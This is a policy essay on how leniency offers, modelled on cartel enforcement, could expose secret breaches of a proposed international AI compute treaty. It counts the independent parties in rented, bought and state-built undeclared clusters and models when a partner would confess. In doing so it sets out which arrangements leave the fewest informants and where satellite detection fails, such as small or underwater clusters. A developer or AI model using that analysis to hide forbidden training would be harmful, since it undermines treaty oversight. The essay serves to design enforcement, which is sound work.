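# Which secret breaches of an AI treaty need several parties, and where an offer of leniency could expose them

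## Secret treaty breaches and the offer of leniency

An AI treaty is an agreement between states that limits the development of powerful artificial intelligence. Several groups of researchers have drafted one, but no state has adopted any of the drafts. If states did adopt one, a developer or government might secretly breach it, and inspectors would need ways to find out. One possible way is to offer leniency, which means promising immunity or a much lighter penalty to a participant who confesses and gives evidence, usually with the best terms for whoever confesses first. Competition authorities have long made this offer to members of price-fixing cartels. Whether it would expose a secret breach of an AI treaty depends a good deal on who takes part in the breach.

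Suppose a developer trains a model that the treaty forbids. A trading firm buys the chips, a second firm houses them, and a third supplies electricity from a private power plant. If all of them know what the chips are for, each has evidence that could expose the others. The trading firm has the invoices, the landlord has the lease and entry logs, the power supplier has the meter readings, and the developer has the model itself. Offering immunity to the first party that reports the breach gives each of the four a reason to report it before the others do.

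Whether an offer of leniency could expose a breach depends on the number of independent parties, meaning organizations or people who take part knowingly, decide for themselves and are not under another participant's orders. If the plant's owner in the story believes that the building is a cold store, the owner is an unwitting supplier with nothing to confess, although the plant's records may still interest an inspector. If the developer owns the chips, the building and the generators, there is no other firm to turn against it. A government program that commands its own chips, site, power and staff (a state-integrated actor) is harder still to expose this way, since any confession would have to come from an official inside it.

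### What the drafts would forbid

The most detailed draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would set up a coalition led by the United States and China and limit the compute, or processing power, that anyone may use to train a model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

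The draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer's government would have to report the run in advance, with its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing at the site. The treaty would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have broken the rule. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which requires far less hardware.

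Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of computing operations, which inspectors can measure. Compute also comes from chips that are expensive, specialized and hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for controlling AI by treaty, describes how advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those few factories could follow each new chip from production to a monitored building. A developer who wants unrecorded chips would then have to get them from someone else, whether a dealer, a previous owner or an insider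 in the supply chain.

Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Scher and colleagues take as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Their draft would ban any group of connected chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no private individual owns enough chips to exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full rated speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. An undeclared cluster is any larger group that its owner should have reported to the inspectors but did not.

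Four of the eight proposals state a limit on training, and the limits differ by a factor of a thousand. One is by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The last two columns give a rough estimate of the cluster that could reach each limit in three months, assuming H100s run at half their rated speed and draw about one kilowatt each, including cooling.

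| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | H100s to reach the ban in three months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 260 | 0.26 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | about 2,600 | 2.6 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 260,000 | 260 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 260,000 | 260 MW |

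Miotti and colleagues would also limit the speed of a cluster, requiring a license at roughly 100 H100s and banning clusters at about 10,000. Aguirre would set those thresholds at roughly 1,000 and 100,000. A developer who assembled 260,000 chips would therefore violate both bans before training anything.

What a breach looks like depends largely on the limit a treaty sets. At 2025 prices, 260 chips cost some $8 million and need no more electricity than a modest commercial building, while 260,000 cost about $8 billion and need the output of a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can mostly find unconcealed facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller facilities quickly become harder to find, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data center above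 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, but the result agrees with their analysis of cooling equipment.

A strict limit makes inspectors more dependent on informants, because the smallest illegal run leaves little for a satellite to see. It also reduces the number of potential informants, because an $8 million purchase needs fewer sellers, landlords and power contracts than an $8 billion one. Better training methods have the same effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that is right, a limit that keeps pace will have to cover ever smaller clusters.

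### No treaty yet

As far as public reporting shows, no government had agreed to any such limit by early December 2026. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and since then there have been talks but little else. In September, seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek a safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The summit that followed produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for a dialogue in November, Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States considers global controls unnecessary, while China is not opposed to oversight within the United Nations.

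The latest understanding between the American and Chinese governments concerns military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report from November, gives the Treasury secretary's account that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China's. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Andrea Miotti, who led the writing of *A Narrow Path*, was still calling for a ban in the autumn, and Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The treaty that any enforcement would depend on has yet to be negotiated, so its designers can still include an offer of leniency.

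### Where leniency comes from

A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Its members cannot enforce the agreement in court, so each relies on the others to keep to it and to keep it secret. A company cannot fix prices alone, and the calls, meetings and messages involved leave each member with evidence against the others. An offer of leniency gives each member reason to worry that another will hand over that evidence.

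The US Justice Department had a leniency policy from 1978, but prosecutors kept wide discretion over whether to grant leniency, so a company that confessed could not be sure of what it would get. Only about one company a year applied. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation had begun, provided that it met the published conditions. A company could now also qualify after an investigation had started, and if a company confessed early, its cooperating officers and employees escaped prosecution too. Applications rose to more than one a month. The rise is good evidence that certainty matters to a company deciding whether to confess, although penalties for cartels grew heavier in the same period and must have contributed.

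Under current American rules, only one company per conspiracy can qualify for leniency, and some have missed out by hours, Richard Powers explained in *A Matter of Trust*, a speech he gave as a deputy head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The company that qualifies pays no criminal fine, its cooperating employees avoid prison, and its customers can sue it only for the damage they suffered, not three times that amount. In the packaged seafood case, StarKist did not obtain leniency and received the maximum fine of $100 million. Bumble Bee received a fine of $25 million, lower only because it could not pay more. Prosecutors charged four executives of the two companies; three pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the fourth.

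To encourage the race, the division lets a company reserve first place with a "marker" as soon as it finds signs of wrongdoing, before its lawyers know whether a crime took place. The company must then investigate itself, hand over documents wherever they are held, and produce witnesses until the last prosecution ends.

Powers named three "cornerstones" of a working leniency program: severe penalties, a real fear of detection, and rules that applicants can predict. An AI treaty would have trouble providing each of these. Treaties bind states, so the penalties for a chip dealer or a landlord would come from national law, and countries might set them very differently. The satellite evidence suggests that detection is weakest for small clusters, and Powers insisted that leniency must be backed by informants, searches and other means of investigation. Outcomes are also harder to predict when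 several governments can punish the same offender. Powers acknowledged that defense lawyers already see the burden of confessing in many jurisdictions as a reason not to confess. A dealer in one country who helped a developer in another would want a promise of leniency from both governments, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body.

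A cartel's members may also have years to fall out, whereas the hypothetical training run in the table lasts three months. After that, the developer has a model that it can copy. A confession in the fourth month would still help to punish those responsible and perhaps to find the copies, but it would come too late to stop the training. Leniency would do the most good while the parties are still gathering chips and signing leases.

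### Confessions and tips

The landlord's lawyer might call the inspectors about the developer in the opening example and offer the landlord's confession in return for immunity. This would be a self-report, a confession by a participant in the breach. A technician who has noticed that the machines do not match the paperwork might also call. The technician would be a whistleblower, an individual insider who reports a breach and may or may not have helped commit it.

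The landlord wants relief from a penalty and must provide documents and testimony to get it. The technician may face no penalty, and mostly needs protection from dismissal or retaliation, perhaps with a reward as well. The technician may know only about one room and a few odd invoices, which can be enough to justify an inspection but would seldom prove who ordered what. A developer that does everything itself has only one possible self-reporter, the company, but it may have dozens of possible whistleblowers on its payroll. Employees do not count as independent parties, because they act under orders, but any of them can report a breach.

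Existing proposals have focused on whistleblowers, such as technicians. Koopmanschap and Barten find whistleblower protections in five of the eight proposals they compare, but their catalog of enforcement measures has no category for leniency to a company that confesses. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers and interviews to help police the ban on research, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research. A treaty could offer both whistleblower protections and leniency, and each can strengthen the other. For example, a landlord who fears that a technician will talk has more reason to confess first.

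The case for adding leniency rests on the claim that leniency works by making partners distrust one another, and so needs partners. The American rule of one immunity per conspiracy fits this claim, since a race to confess needs at least two parties. But a company acting alone might still confess if it expected inspectors or its own staff to expose it, so immunity could have some value even without partners. Partners may also have no reason to distrust one another, for instance if one family owns all the firms or a government shields everyone involved. Settling how far the claim holds requires a procedure for counting the independent parties in a given breach and a model of when one of them would gain by reporting it.

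## How to count the parties who could report a breach

The count has seven steps:

1. State the breach and its size.
2. List the inputs it needs: chips, building, cooling, power, network, staff and money.
3. Name who controls each input.
4. Ask whether each of those parties must know the purpose, and remove those who need not.
5. Merge parties that answer to one owner or one government.
6. Remove parties that no offer reaches, because they face no penalty or cannot report safely.
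7. Classify the breach as having no, one, few or many possible reporters.

Steps 1 to 3 produce a long list of names, and steps 4 to 6 shorten it to the independent parties that an offer of leniency could reach. Whether any of them would accept depends on the penalty each expects and how likely each thinks discovery is, which the count does not measure.

This section uses the example of an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. A developer could rent the cluster from a cloud firm, or buy the chips through intermediaries and run them itself. A government could also build the cluster for its own program. The firms and agencies in the example are fictional.

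### The breach and its inputs

What counts as a breach depends on the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so this cluster would be a breach before it trained anything. If its chips ran at half their rated speed, it would pass the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half days. Under Aguirre's proposal, the same cluster would be illegal only because it had no license. At that speed, it would need more than six years to reach his training limit of 10^27 FLOP.

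The wording of a treaty duty determines who would have to know about a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that organizations declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. If a cloud firm fails to declare a cluster it owns, the firm would have to know about the breach, because the duty to declare was its own. If the firm declared the cluster but a customer lied about a training run on it, the firm may not know.

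Chips belong at the top of the list of inputs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than search for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because developers can increasingly split one training run across many buildings. A narrow supply chain also makes counting easier, since fewer firms could be the source. Baker and colleagues rate chips as relatively specialized for AI, electricity as specialized only in some cases, and water as not specialized. They use these ratings to explain why inspectors should monitor computing power, but the ratings also help identify which suppliers are likely to know what they are supplying. Unlike a water company, a firm that sells thousands of AI chips can guess what the buyer wants them for.

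Hiding the cluster may require additional inputs, and any firm that helps with concealment belongs on the list. For example, Baker and colleagues note that a violator who builds under water to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. They expect that hiding a data center underground or inside another kind of facility would also take more accomplices than building it openly.

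### Who controls each input

The party to name for each input is whoever could have withheld it. For chips, that party can be hard to identify. Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this work, think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The example needs only one percent of that number. A developer that kept quiet about chips it already owned would have no accomplice among the sellers.

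The table gives a list for each arrangement. In the two private arrangements, the server maker sold the chips lawfully before the treaty took effect.

| Input | Rented | Bought through intermediaries | Built by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | cloud firm, server maker | five trading firms, server maker, freight company | state chip company |
| Building | cloud firm's property subsidiary | landlord | army engineers |
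| Cooling | cooling contractor | cooling contractor | foreign equipment maker |
| Power | utility | utility | state utility |
| Network | telecom company | telecom company | state telecom company |
| Staff | developer | developer | national laboratory, program office |
| Money | bank | bank, developer's front company | finance ministry |

This makes eight names for the rented cluster, fourteen for the bought one and eight for the state's.

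### Who must know the purpose

A party counts only if the breach could not happen without that party knowing about it. The test is strict because a violator will tell as few people as possible. It therefore gives the minimum number of parties who would know, and others may guess.

In the rented arrangement, the cloud firm must know about the breach, because it left the cluster out of its declarations. Its property subsidiary must know what the building holds. The developer must know because inspectors would be monitoring its work if the cluster were declared, and none has appeared. The server maker, the contractor, the utility, the telecom company and the bank can all do their part without learning that the cluster is undeclared, so the count falls from eight parties to three.

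The count for the bought cluster falls from fourteen parties to seven, leaving the developer, its front company and the five trading firms, each of which has to keep 2,000 chips off the treaty's records. The count for the state's cluster falls from eight to four, leaving the program office, the laboratory, the finance ministry and the chip company. The army engineers, state utility and state telecom company could believe they were working on an ordinary military site.

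European competition law draws this line more widely. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had overseen a cartel of chemical companies, hosted its meetings and passed market data among its members. According to Mondaq's *Consultancy Firms Not Immune From Cartel Fines*, the court asked whether a firm intended to contribute to the common aim, and whether it either knew what the others were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The landlord of the bought cluster might well be liable under that test. Someone who lets a building to an unfamiliar company, and sees 10 megawatts of cooling equipment arrive but no inspectors, could reasonably foresee the problem. If the freight company were liable too, the count at this step would be nine instead of seven.

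Baker and colleagues suggest a related rule for cloud providers. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than international inspectors would, so its failure to report could indicate that it is complicit. Rules of this kind increase the number of parties who could report a breach, because a landlord who faces a penalty for not asking questions has something to confess. But an honest supplier who fears punishment for missing the signs may hide records that would have helped the inspectors. Limiting the duty to suppliers of specialized inputs, especially chips, would keep most of the benefit, since those suppliers have the best chance of noticing a breach.

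### One owner, one decision

The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that, under antitrust law, a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. Step 5 applies the same idea for a practical reason. A confession by the property subsidiary would expose its parent, and the parent's directors would decide whether the subsidiary confessed. Two firms count as one party if the same people would decide whether each one confesses.

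The rented cluster therefore has two parties, the cloud firm and the developer. In the bought arrangement, the developer owns the front company and two of the trading firms share an owner, so the seven names count as five parties. The four remaining names in the state's arrangement count as one party because one government directs them all.

A party that depends on another but isn't owned by it is harder to classify. A trading firm that earns most of its income from the developer is under heavy pressure to keep quiet, but it can still decide to report, so it counts separately. A private cloud firm counts as one party with its government if officials back the breach and can order the firm to be silent. In that case, if the developer is from the same country, the two parties to the rented cluster might also count as one.

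### Organizations and people

The count so far covers organizations, although each consists of people who can talk. One reason for counting organizations is that a company's confession has to come from the people who run it. An earlier text of the US Department of Justice's leniency policy required the confession to be "truly a corporate act", rather than isolated confessions by individual executives. The department's warnings reflect this. In *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*, Jonathan Kanter, who then led the division, told corporate boards, executives and their lawyers what they stood to lose if someone else got leniency first.

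The current leniency policy, in the *Criminal Enforcement* chapter of the US Department of Justice's manual, is open to individuals as well as organizations. According to *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, an employee may apply without the company if the Antitrust Division does not yet know of the crime. The program is designed to set companies and their employees at odds. If a company decides not to confess, an employee may face prison, and the company knows that the employee can apply alone.

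Counting people instead of organizations gives much larger numbers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers listed for three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Such lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain data centers. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a developer who spread a training run over sites small enough to escape registration would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each. MIRI concludes that the developer could never guarantee the silence of every technician. However, one company could employ all the technicians, in which case the count of organizations would be one.

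These two numbers should stay separate, because a trading firm's owner can usually prove who ordered the chips and a technician seldom can. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could use a small, well-vetted group and divide the work so that few people understand it. They also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would shrink the staff further, though some people would probably remain to manage the project and maintain the buildings. MIRI's argument is convincing for tens of thousands of sites but much less so for one building with fifty trusted employees.

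A treaty can make employees behave more like independent parties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests that high-risk organizations submit regular statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. If a false signature carried a personal penalty, each person who signed falsely would have something to confess and a reason to worry about whether the others would confess.

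### Parties that no offer reaches

One of the trading firms in the bought arrangement operates in a country outside the treaty, where reselling chips is legal. It faces no penalty, so immunity offers it nothing, and the count for that arrangement falls from five to four. The government that built its own cluster does not count either, which leaves zero parties for that cluster. Its own prosecutors will not charge it, and other governments would have to respond with sanctions or other pressure, which immunity from prosecution does not affect.

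Other parties would benefit from leniency but cannot ask for it safely. Baker and colleagues note that the usual tools for private communication do not protect people who work under video surveillance or on compromised computers. They propose that employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell a whistleblower from a colleague on a routine visit. A company director in a country that backs the breach may need more than a private place to report. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, along with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

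It helps to record why each name was dropped at this step, because the remedies differ. A reward may persuade the trading firm outside the treaty to report, but immunity would not. A safe channel helps only those who already have a reason to report.

The treaty's leniency rules can also remove a party from the count. The earlier American policy text refused leniency to a company that had coerced others or had clearly led or originated the crime. An AI treaty that copied this rule would probably exclude the developer, leaving one party for the rented cluster and three for the bought one. Such rules may also change how violators organize. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) attributes the hiring of AC-Treuhand to the concern that a cartel member who policed the others might be treated as the ringleader and lose the chance of immunity. The chemical companies had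 AC-Treuhand, an outsider, do the policing instead, but one of them still confessed.

An AI treaty should probably deny leniency only to parties who coerced others, though many people would object to letting the instigator go free. The developer is often the only party that knows where every copy of the model is, and excluding it as the instigator would halve the number of parties who could report in the rented case.

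The table shows the count at each stage.

| Arrangement | Names listed (step 3) | Must know the purpose (step 4) | Separate decision-makers (step 5) | Within reach of an offer (step 6) | Class (step 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | few |
| Bought through intermediaries | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 | few |
| Built by a state | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none |

### None, one, few or many

Leniency is thought to work mainly by making partners distrust one another, so a breach that only one party could report should be classed separately. If no party could report it, inspectors must rely on whistleblowers, intelligence or measurement.

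The line between few and many parties is a convention, and seven is a reasonable place to draw it. If each of *n* parties independently reports with probability *p*, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 19 percent with two parties, 34 percent with four and 52 percent with seven. So with seven or more parties, a violator is more likely than not to be exposed, even if each party has only a 10 percent chance of reporting. For employees who each have a one percent chance of reporting, it takes about 70 to reach 50 percent.

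The formula makes the crude assumption that each party decides independently whether to report. Partners who suspect each other are more likely to report than it implies, and partners who share a loyalty or a fear are less likely. The classes are useful for comparing arrangements, but the percentages are too rough to use as forecasts.

### How the count goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to count contracts, which overstates how many parties could report a breach. The papers for the bought cluster list fourteen names, but only four of those named can use an offer of leniency. The overstatement grows as the violator takes more precautions. A developer who adds three more front companies adds three more contracts, so the breach looks riskier although nobody new can report it.

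A second mistake is to count unwitting suppliers as conspirators. A designer who counted the utility that serves the rented cluster would overestimate the effect of a leniency offer, because the utility has nothing to confess. Baker and colleagues observe that people unaware of a violation may still know things that contradict a violator's declarations, but inspectors can ask them for this information without offering immunity.

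Counts also go wrong when they ignore time, since some parties matter only while the cluster is being built. An underwater data center is an extreme case. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cable, and that perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cable such a site needs. A violator would need the operator of one of those ships to install the cable, but would hardly need it afterward unless the cable had to be repaired.

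Running a cluster, by contrast, requires people on site throughout training. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, the example cluster would have nearly five a day. Some faults need hands-on repair, such as reseating a connector or cleaning a fiber cable.

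The bought cluster involves more parties than the rented one in total, but fewer during training. While the developer is buying chips, four parties could use an offer of leniency. After the last delivery, three of the four have finished their work and the developer no longer needs them. Their owners can still confess, and they keep their invoices, but they may not know where the chips ended up. The rented cluster has only two parties, but both must keep cooperating every day until the training ends. For a treaty meant to stop a run in progress, the number of parties active during training matters more than the total.

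### Sorting by target and sorting by party

Existing schemes sort breaches by what inspectors need to check. Koopmanschap and Barten define three tasks around a "control regime" of monitored facilities. Inspectors must prevent violations inside those facilities, ensure that newly made chips enter them, and find existing chips outside them. Baker and colleagues set four subgoals. For declared uses of large clusters, inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate (1.A) and whether the declared activity follows the rules (1.B). They also look for undeclared uses of declared clusters (2.A) and for undeclared clusters (2.B).

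These schemes are useful for deciding where to put cameras, inspectors and satellites, but they do not separate breaches by the number of accomplices. All three versions of the 10,000-chip cluster are hidden capacity in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme and fall under 2.B in Baker and colleagues' scheme, provided that the chips existed before the treaty, but their counts are two, four and zero. Breaches under different headings can also have the same count. A developer that falsifies the record of a declared run (1.A) and a developer that hides chips it has always owned (2.B) may each be the only party.

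Baker and colleagues come closest to a count by listing the employees who would have information about each type of violation. For an undeclared cluster, the list includes construction and operations staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance and procurement. For a false declaration, it is much shorter and includes no suppliers. The type of breach therefore gives a first hint of where reporters might be. But many of the people listed would not recognize what they know about as a violation, and the list does not show who gives them orders.

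Scher groups 28 verification methods by target and places whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. He distinguishes three kinds of violator: secret state programs, established organizations that the authorities already know, and rogue researchers with fewer resources. Classifying violators this way comes closer to counting the parties who could report a breach, because a state can command most of what it needs, while a small group of researchers has to get its chips from someone else.

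The number of parties who could report a breach depends on how the violator arranges it. Baker and colleagues argue that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. The designer of a leniency offer should therefore look for the lowest count among the arrangements open to each violator. That count may be two for a developer who has to rent chips and one for a developer with undeclared chips of its own. A state with its own chip industry can reduce it to zero, and Scher and Thiergart consider well-resourced states the primary threat.

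## When a partner in a secret breach will report it

A leniency offer works only if the party it reaches would rather confess than keep quiet. One of the trading firms that supplied the undeclared cluster, for example, may expect a last payment and further orders if the secret holds. It pays a penalty if inspectors discover the breach, and the same penalty if another participant confesses first and gets the immunity. A simple model of this choice shows how much a partner must distrust the others before it will report.

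### Silence or confession

Let *b* be what the firm gains from continued secrecy and *F* the penalty if the breach comes to light. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors find the breach by ordinary means, such as satellites or audits, and *r* the chance that another participant reports it. Whoever reports first pays nothing but gives up the gain, so reporting is worth zero. If nobody else reports, silence is worth the gain minus the expected penalty, *b* − *pF*. If someone does, silence costs *F*. Altogether, silence is worth

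(1 − *r*)(*b* − *pF*) − *rF*

and it stops paying once *r* exceeds (*b* − *pF*) / (*b* − *pF* + *F*).

Suppose that *b* is 10 and *F* is 100, in the same units, and *p* is 5 percent. If the firm trusts its partners completely, silence is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so it keeps quiet. Each percentage point of *r* lowers that value by 1.05, so the value becomes negative once *r* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8 percent, and even a firm that is 95 percent sure of its partners should confess.

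The 5 percent is a reasonable guess for a three-month training run. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) cites several studies that put a cartel's chance of detection and conviction at 10 to 20 percent a year, or about 3 to 5 percent over three months. A penalty of ten times the gain is a more optimistic assumption about enforcement, and a treaty might not achieve it.

### Why numbers matter

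Suppose that the breach has *n* parties and that each of the firm's partners reports independently with probability *s*, so that *r* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(*n* − 1). With two parties, the firm does better to report than to stay silent once *s* exceeds 4.8 percent. This threshold falls to 1.6 percent with four parties, about 1.2 percent with five and about 0.5 percent with ten, so in a large group the firm has reason to report even if it thinks each partner is very unlikely to.

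These figures are thresholds, not predictions of how often people will confess. If every party fully trusts the others, silence is worth 5 to each, whether there are two parties or ten. If every party expects the others to rush to the inspectors, each does best to rush too. Both outcomes are stable, and the threshold lies between them. A larger group is closer to the threshold, so a smaller shock can move it from silence to a race to report.

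The shock could be a change in the chance of detection, as in a 2008 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. According to Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, cartel members in that model never confess when the authority is unlikely to discover and convict them. When it is likely to, the cartel collapses and they all race to apply for leniency. In the numbers above, raising *p* from 5 to 9 percent lowers the threshold for *r* from 4.8 to 1 percent. Above 10 percent, even a firm that trusts its partners completely does better by reporting.

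Spagnolo points out in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey of the field, that in models where nothing changes, conspirators who can foresee everything either never start or never confess. The only reports therefore come from groups that formed before the leniency program existed. Later confessions require some surprise, which an AI treaty's inspectors could create by announcing a new detection method or visiting a supplier unexpectedly.

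### A party with no partners

When *n* is 1, *r* is zero, because nobody else can report the breach. Silence is worth 5 in the example, and immunity alone does not change that. Confession is the better choice only if the chance of detection rises above 10 percent or the authorities offer a reward worth more than 5.

Economists found a use for leniency toward lone offenders before they applied it to cartels. Spagnolo describes how Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that lighter penalties for those who confess reduce the cost of enforcement, because the authorities have fewer offenders left to find. Suppose an offender has already taken the whole gain and faces an expected penalty of 5. If confessing brings a certain penalty of 4, the offender does better to confess. The offense is still almost as unattractive as before, and the authorities don't have to search for the offender.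 The penalty for confessing must stay above zero, because otherwise an offender could take the gain and then confess without being punished.

This argument fits a developer that has finished a forbidden training run and got what it wanted from the model. It fits poorly while the developer is still secretly training or using the model, because confessing would mean giving up the gain.

Rewarding lone offenders for confessing could also lead people to commit a breach in order to collect the reward. For groups, Spagnolo's solution is to pay the reward out of the other members' fines and keep it below the total of those fines, so that the members cannot profit by taking turns to confess. This does not work for a lone offender, who has no partners whose fines could fund the reward.

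### What the simple version leaves out

The model assumes that a party that decides to report will certainly be first. If two parties might report at the same moment and chance decides which one gets immunity, reporting becomes riskier. The threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent for a pair and from 1.2 to about 2.4 percent per partner for a group of five, so larger groups are still easier to push into reporting.

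A firm that confesses can also face lawsuits, penalties in other countries and retaliation. The government might not keep its promise, and if there were a 20 percent chance of that, confessing would cost the firm 20 on average. Powers said that prosecutors in the American program had revoked a conditional grant of leniency only once, in the Stolt-Nielsen case. A new treaty would have no such record to reassure a dealer.

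The table shows how the thresholds move when one assumption changes and the rest stay as in the example.

| Case | Chance of a report by anyone else at which silence stops paying | The same, per partner, with five parties | With ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Detection chance of 9% instead of 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Confession costs 20 | 24% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
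| Penalty of 20 instead of 100 | 31% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Gain of 100 instead of 10 | 49% | 15% | 7.2% |

Members of a group of ten facing a weak penalty must distrust each partner almost as much as members of a pair facing a strong one before any of them will report the breach. Extra parties can therefore partly make up for a weak penalty.

The model also simplifies by having a single period, whereas a supplier's remaining gain from secrecy shrinks as the payments arrive. Once a trading firm has delivered its last chips and been paid, *b* is close to zero. If it can keep the money, silence then has an expected loss of 5, so confession is better unless it would lose the firm more than 5. Evidence from cartels gives this some support. Zhou and Gartner's *Delays in Leniency Application* examined 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that conspirators often apply long after their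 cartel has collapsed, when there is no longer a shared profit to protect.

The thresholds also assume that partners decide independently, so they are too low for a group bound by a shared loyalty.

### How leniency can help the conspirators

Leniency also lowers the expected penalty for a breach. In *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, one of the first formal studies of the subject, Motta and Polo show that reduced fines encourage firms to break up a cartel but also lower the expected cost of joining one. They mainly examined whether firms already under investigation should qualify, and concluded that such firms usually should, because confessions make convictions easier and free the authority's staff to look for other cartels.

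In the model, leniency after detection can weaken deterrence. Suppose inspectors have found a breach with two parties, and both rush to confess. Each has an even chance of immunity, so the expected penalty falls by half. If the full penalty were 250, a 5 percent chance of detection would give each party an expected penalty of 12.5, more than the gain of 10, and neither would join. With leniency after detection, the expected penalty is 6.25, so joining is worthwhile again unless they distrust each other enough. In a group of ten, leniency lowers the expected penalty by only a tenth, so the policy weakens deterrence most when there are few parties. In a later model, Harrington calls this loss of deterrence the "cartel amnesty effect" and concludes that an authority should grant leniency only when the confession greatly improves its chance of a conviction.

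Motta and Polo also reached some surprising conclusions, for example that the first firm to confess need not get better terms than the rest. Spagnolo traces these to the assumption that a firm cheating on its cartel can no longer be convicted of having belonged to it. Such a firm has no fine to escape, so it never needs to confess on its own. Without that assumption, a firm can cheat on its partners and report them on the same day, which avoids the fine and makes the cartel harder to hold together. In Spagnolo's models, the best policy gives all the benefits of leniency to the first firm to report, since that sets each member's interests most sharply against the group's.

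Another danger is that conspirators can use leniency to threaten one another. Spagnolo and Paolo Buccirossi studied illegal deals in which one side performs before the other, as when an official grants a favor and then waits for the bribe. Suppose a dealer has delivered chips to a secret cluster and the developer refuses to pay. Without leniency, the dealer cannot credibly threaten to report, because it would face the full penalty itself. With immunity on offer, the threat is credible and the developer pays, so leniency helps enforce the deal it was meant to break up.

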